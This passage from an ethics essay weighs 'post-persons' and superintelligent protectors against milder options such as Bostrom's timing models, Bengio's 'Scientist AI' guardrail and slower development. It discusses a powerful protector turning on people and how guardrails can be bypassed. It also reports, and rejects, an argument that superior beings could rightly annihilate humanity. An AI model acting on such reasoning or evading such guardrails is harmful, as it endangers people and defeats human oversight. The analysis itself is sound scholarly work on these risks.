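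Persson's charge of bias also concerns proportionality. In *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?*, Persson (2013) points out that what is bad for ordinary people may not be bad overall, because the benefits to post-persons might morally outweigh the burdens on everyone else. He thinks Agar hasn't shown otherwise. In *We must not create beings with moral standing superior to our own*, Agar (2013) holds that significant benefits for the enhanced would not morally compensate for victimising the worst-off unenhanced people. He was answering Persson's criticism of the earlier book rather than the charge of bias, but his answer is relevant to both.

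Agar's position is stronger than Persson's if people have rights. A surgeon who kills a visitor for his organs can't dismiss objections to the killing as biased in favour of the visitor. Persson's point is stronger against anyone who judges post-persons only by their consequences, because a consequentialist has no reason to leave out the enhanced. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, suggests an intermediate position, that enhancement might make ordinary people less immune to permissible harm without making the overall distribution of immunity worse, because the enhanced would become more immune. But that gain would be little consolation to the people who had lost immunity.

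A milder version of the proposal, in which everyone became a post-person, would avoid much of this dispute because no ordinary people would be left to sacrifice. It is doubtful that planners could achieve this, since some people would refuse, and the first people enhanced would have a higher status than those still waiting.

### Doubts about higher status

Vojin Rakić, who later reviewed the debate, reads Michael Hauskeller and, arguably, David Wasserman as thinking that post-persons are unlikely but not undesirable. Hauskeller regards talk of moral status mainly as shorthand for differences in what beings can do and suffer. A rock, for example, can't be hurt because it has no feelings. On this view, an enhanced being might have additional interests, but that wouldn't mean its interests generally counted for more than ours. Wasserman doubts that cognitively superior beings would sincerely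 conclude that they had a higher status, or that we should believe them if they did. He also questions whether it would be wrong to create beings just because meeting their needs would take a lot of resources.

If they are right, the particular harm Agar describes is unlikely, and planners should give it less weight when assessing proportionality. But post-persons could still be dangerous. In *The Perils of Post-Persons*, Sparrow (2012) thinks the most important question is whether they would sacrifice our interests, not whether that would be justified. Humans abuse animals terribly, even though animals' suffering matters morally, and exploit some primates that have as good a claim to be persons as many human beings. Sparrow imagines creatures that live for 100,000 years and regard us as gadflies who can't sustain a thought long enough to reason.

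The danger Sparrow describes is closer to that of the original Protector option, in which the protector might turn on people. Agar rules out this danger by assuming that post-persons would be just. Planners can't make that assumption, so they have to add the chance of mistreatment to the chance of permissible sacrifice.

### The case for morally better beings

In *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, Rakić (2015) thinks the danger depends on what kind of post-persons people create. He criticises Agar for assuming that only cognitive abilities could give post-persons a higher moral status. Most people know right from wrong but don't always act on it. Rakić admits that he might take the last seat on a bus from a pregnant woman because he was tired. He argues that a being that always did what it thought it ought to do would be different enough from us to have a higher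 moral status.

Rakić expects morally enhanced beings to treat us well. He reasons that people are more reluctant to exterminate chimpanzees or dogs than cockroaches, and that morally enhanced beings would have stronger inhibitions than people do. They would also owe their existence to us. He still doesn't rule out that they would sacrifice some of us in supreme emergencies or opportunities. Rakić and Sparrow draw opposite conclusions from the way humans treat animals, but neither conclusion is well supported, because all the evidence comes from humans, a single species that wasn't designed to be good.

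Rakić also gives an argument that he considers deductive. Morally enhanced beings make better moral judgements than ordinary people, and post-persons as he defines them are morally enhanced, so they make better moral judgements than ordinary people. If they decided to annihilate us, their decision would therefore be morally superior to our wish to go on living. He adds that we have a duty to improve our moral judgements, and concludes that we have a duty to create post-persons.

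The argument doesn't prove this much. Someone who usually makes better judgements can still be wrong on a particular occasion, and a decision to annihilate humanity is irreversible, so we shouldn't accept it on the judge's reputation alone. A being that always acts on its moral beliefs is also more dangerous than we are if those beliefs are false, because weakness of will sometimes stops people from carrying out terrible plans. Rakić does say that moral enhancement includes better understanding, but planners would then need a way to check that the understanding was better. And a duty to improve our own judgement doesn't obviously require us to create someone else with better judgement.

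None of this relies on post-persons preventing a catastrophe. Rakić thinks that a wish for the human species to survive can be little more than "species narcissism", so his view fits poorly with the purpose of planners who only want to save people. But he does mention that they could take the milder course of postponing post-persons, or of creating them gradually so that everyone had time to prepare. He regards both as understandable concessions to the wish to survive.

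In *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, Parker Crutchfield argues for post-persons as protectors. He thinks humans are too morally deficient, and perhaps not clever enough, to cooperate against threats such as climate change, weapons of mass destruction and runaway AI. Post-persons would be better placed to prevent these catastrophes, especially if they became morally better through cognitive enhancement. They would also want to help us, because they would be at least as good as the best humans, who put other people's interests before their own. One of his examples is Leopold Socha, a Polish sewer inspector who risked his life to hide Jews from the Nazis in the sewers of Lvov.

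Crutchfield relies on Peter Singer's principle that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He sees no downside for ordinary people's interests unless Agar is right that post-persons would put their own interests first. Moral post-persons would not do that, because if they did, they wouldn't be better than Socha and so wouldn't be moral post-persons.

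That last step is true by definition, so it can't reassure the planners. They are choosing whether to give people a drug or change their genes, which might produce "moral post-persons" or something worse. Under Crutchfield's definition, the risk lies in whether the planners have created post-persons rather than in how post-persons will behave. He also says that if post-persons turned out to have quite different moral capacities from our exemplars, this would show that we had been wrong about morality and needed their correction, but he could say this however badly they behaved.

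People do misjudge moral exemplars. Crutchfield's other example is Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities, where volunteers live with people who have mental disabilities. In 2020 an inquiry for L'Arche found credible evidence that Vanier had sexually abused women over many years, some of whom had come to him for spiritual guidance. This suggests that admiration is a poor test of whom to trust with enormous power, though it doesn't undermine the communities' good work.

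Singer's principle also gives little guidance about milder alternatives. It concerns whether people can prevent a catastrophe without sacrificing too much, and more than one option may meet that condition. Crutchfield mentions a milder option when he considers the objection that nobody could be better than the best human beings. Even then, he says, a world full of moral exemplars would promote people's interests better than the present one. If so, planners could aim for better human beings without trying to create beings of a higher status. Agar's distinction between improving moral dispositions and raising moral status allows for this, and he doesn't argue against improving dispositions.

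A defender of post-persons can reply that this milder option isn't effective enough. Thousands of Sochas might still be unable to agree on a climate treaty or stop a runaway AI, and the intelligence needed for those tasks might also bring higher status. Rakić has a different reply. He thinks that always acting on one's moral beliefs gives a being higher status. On his view, a sufficiently successful programme of moral improvement would create post-persons whether or not anyone intended to. *Weak transhumanism* (2023) presents moderate enhancement as a path to radical enhancement. If one leads to the other, planners who choose the moderate programme have to account for some of the radical programme's risk, although they would have more chances to stop.

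Post-persons could help prevent a catastrophe because of their abilities and willingness to help. Their moral status does not contribute to this benefit, and it is the source of the harm Agar describes. Planners therefore have good reason to look for those abilities without the status. AI might offer this, and a machine with no moral status would not be entitled to sacrifice anyone for its own good, but it could still kill people.

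### Superintelligence as protection from other risks

Most of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about the danger that a superintelligent AI would pursue goals harmful to humanity. But Bostrom also notes that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could reduce other existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. For example, it might develop vaccines quickly or help people manage dangerous weapons safely.

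He distinguishes two kinds of risk that delay affects differently. A "state risk" comes from being in a certain situation and accumulates the longer the situation lasts, such as the risk of an asteroid impact before people can deflect asteroids. A "step risk" comes from making a transition and doesn't grow just because the transition takes longer. Creating superintelligence is mainly a step risk. Building it sooner would shorten people's exposure to state risks, while building it later would give researchers more time to make the step safer.

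The order in which technologies arrive also matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and another new technology carries an independent 5% risk. If the other technology comes first, people face both risks, for a total of 14.5%. If superintelligence comes first and makes the other technology safe, they face only the 10% risk. Letting the other technology come first is better only if the extra time cuts the risk from superintelligence to below about 5.3%.

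That is a real advantage, but it assumes that only superintelligence can make the other technology safer. If ordinary regulation would cut that technology's risk from 5% to 1%, the risk from superintelligence would only have to fall from 10% to about 9.1% for the delay to be worthwhile. So the case for building superintelligence early as protection is weak if ordinary measures work against the other risks.

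Natural risks add little to the argument for creating a powerful protector. Humans have survived for roughly 300,000 years, and if natural risks had a 1% chance of wiping them out each century, they would almost certainly be extinct by now. Waiting a few decades therefore involves little danger from asteroids and volcanoes. The argument is strongest for dangers that people are creating now, such as engineered pandemics, because humans have no similar record of surviving them.

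Some of those dangers come from other people's AI. Someone might build a superintelligence to prevent a more reckless group from building one first. This protector would create the same kind of risk it is meant to reduce, so an agreement among the groups could remove both the danger and the need for protection, if they kept to it.

### Bostrom's timing analysis

In a 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes a more personal case for building superintelligence. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone alive will die of something and a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He counts only the interests of people who already exist.

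In his simplest model, people have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence worked out well, they might keep the low death rate of healthy young adults, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it worked out badly, everyone would die at once. Building it immediately then increases life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

where p is the probability of disaster. This is true whenever p is below about 97%.

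The result looks less startling given how much it depends on the 1,400 years. The next table shows how the highest acceptable probability of disaster changes if survivors would gain only 20 years, or if planners weigh each year of life they take five times as heavily as each year they add.

| Life expectancy if it works out well | All years count equally | Years taken count five times |
|---|---|---|
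| 1,400 years | 97% | 87% |
| 60 years | 33% | 9% |

Weighting inflicted harm heavily makes little difference when 1,400 years are at stake, but when only 60 are, it lowers the acceptable risk from one in three to less than one in ten. So a small change in how optimistic planners are about medicine can matter more than their theory of rights.

The baseline matters even more. The 97% figure compares immediate superintelligence with never having it, but most people who favour caution want to wait until it is safer. Suppose that waiting ten years would make it perfectly safe. Building it today would then give existing people a longer life expectancy only if the chance of disaster was below roughly 7 or 8%, the share of them who would die during the wait.

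Waiting won't eliminate the risk, so its value depends on how quickly the risk falls. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If the risk is now 10%, a year's delay benefits existing people on average only if it lowers the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. If the risk is 50%, the delay has to lower it by about 0.4 points. These rates of progress are demanding but not impossible, and nobody knows whether safety researchers could sustain them.

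Bostrom's fuller models account for this kind of progress, as well as people's preference for earlier benefits, the quality of life before and after superintelligence, and the possibility that each additional year of life is worth less than the one before. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Giving extra weight to the worst-off generally favours moving sooner, and he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

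The milder alternative that Bostrom compares with superintelligence is the same machine at a later date. Planners would also need to compare superintelligence with narrower medical AI, which might provide some of the extra years of life without endangering everyone.

His surgery analogy also leaves out consent. A patient decides whether to have her own operation, but the people who launched a superintelligence would decide for eight billion others, who would have different reasons to accept the risk. A man of 80 may die before a safer version is ready, while a woman of 20 can probably wait for it, so developers who launched early would risk her life partly to save his. Agar's distinction between emergencies and opportunities also applies. Old age might count as an emergency, though everybody has always faced it. If a thousand extra years of life is instead an opportunity, Agar would say that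 nobody may sacrifice ordinary people to get it, although he was discussing deliberate sacrifice rather than a gamble in which everyone might win.

The answer also changes for someone who counts future people. Human extinction would then be a far greater loss than the deaths of those now alive, and a delay of some decades would matter relatively little. Planners can reasonably give priority to people who exist, but a rule that gives no weight to future generations would permit nuclear waste that starts harming people only after two centuries.

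### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose a different kind of system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They think that planning and acting in pursuit of goals is what makes superintelligent agents so dangerous. Their "Scientist AI" would try to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain its data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system would express its uncertainty as probabilities instead of committing to a single theory.

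They suggest that such a system could speed up scientific research, including research on AI safety. It could also serve as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the estimate was above a set limit.

Scientist AI is the closest real counterpart to the Milder option. If researchers could use it to design vaccines and forecast dangers, people might get much of the protection they want from superintelligence without creating an agent that could turn on them. The extra danger of a superintelligent agent would then be hard to justify under the necessity test, even if Scientist AI couldn't do everything the agent could.

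Critics can question whether it is available and whether it would work well enough. Bengio set up a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea, but nobody has shown that it can match the most capable agents. Someone could turn a very good question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. A guardrail protects people only from agents that have to pass through it, so it would not stop a hostile government's agent, or a rogue agent acting too fast for people to consult anyone. A superintelligent protector might be able to stop both.

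The best reply is that both options should meet the same standard of proof. Nobody has shown how to build a superintelligent agent that reliably protects people either. If planners may assume they will solve that problem in time, they should be as generous in their assumptions about Scientist AI. The objection about fast or hostile agents is harder to answer. It suggests that Scientist AI also needs controls on who may build agents, and those controls depend on other developers and governments.

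### Slower development and the argument that others will build it

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that month that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

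A company can admit evaluators whenever it likes, but it can't coordinate an industry by itself. Whether slower development is an option therefore depends on who is choosing. One company may only be able to campaign for it, while the leading companies and their governments could slow development by acting together, even if each is reluctant.

Developers have long defended their work by saying that others would do it anyway. Anthropic has described its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. Such arguments work only if the developer's systems are safer than those they displace, and if its success doesn't mainly encourage competitors to hurry.

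Amodei's proposal makes the argument harder to rely on without qualification, because it depends on companies and governments being able to change the pace of development. Someone who believes they can do this can't also treat rivals' plans as fixed. The best defence of a developer who keeps building is that it can press for an agreement now while preparing in case nobody signs one. That position is consistent as long as the developer would actually slow down if the others did.

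In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Magnus Vinding finds it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would be beneficial overall, and thinks most advocates of a pause are overconfident. He doesn't oppose campaigning for one, but he expects other work to reduce future suffering more. A pause might bind only the most careful developers and let the others catch up. Computer chips would also keep improving, so progress could be sudden when the pause ended.

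These are good objections to a pause by one country or company with no plan for using the time. They are weaker against a verified agreement that includes the main competitors and funds safety research. Such an agreement would be more effective, but it is also much harder to arrange. Planners shouldn't compare superintelligence with a perfect agreement they are unlikely to get, or with a hasty pause that no sensible planner would choose.

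Superintelligence can also be compared with delay combined with other measures. During a slowdown, governments could keep improving vaccines and disease surveillance, and researchers could use Scientist AI or other narrow systems where these are ready. This combination could be the better choice even if it achieved less than a successful superintelligence would. It is vulnerable to a rival who ignores the slowdown and builds a dangerous agent. If that is likely and no milder measure could stop it, the case for a protector becomes much stronger, but developers would still have to show that their protector could stop the rival without being just as dangerous.
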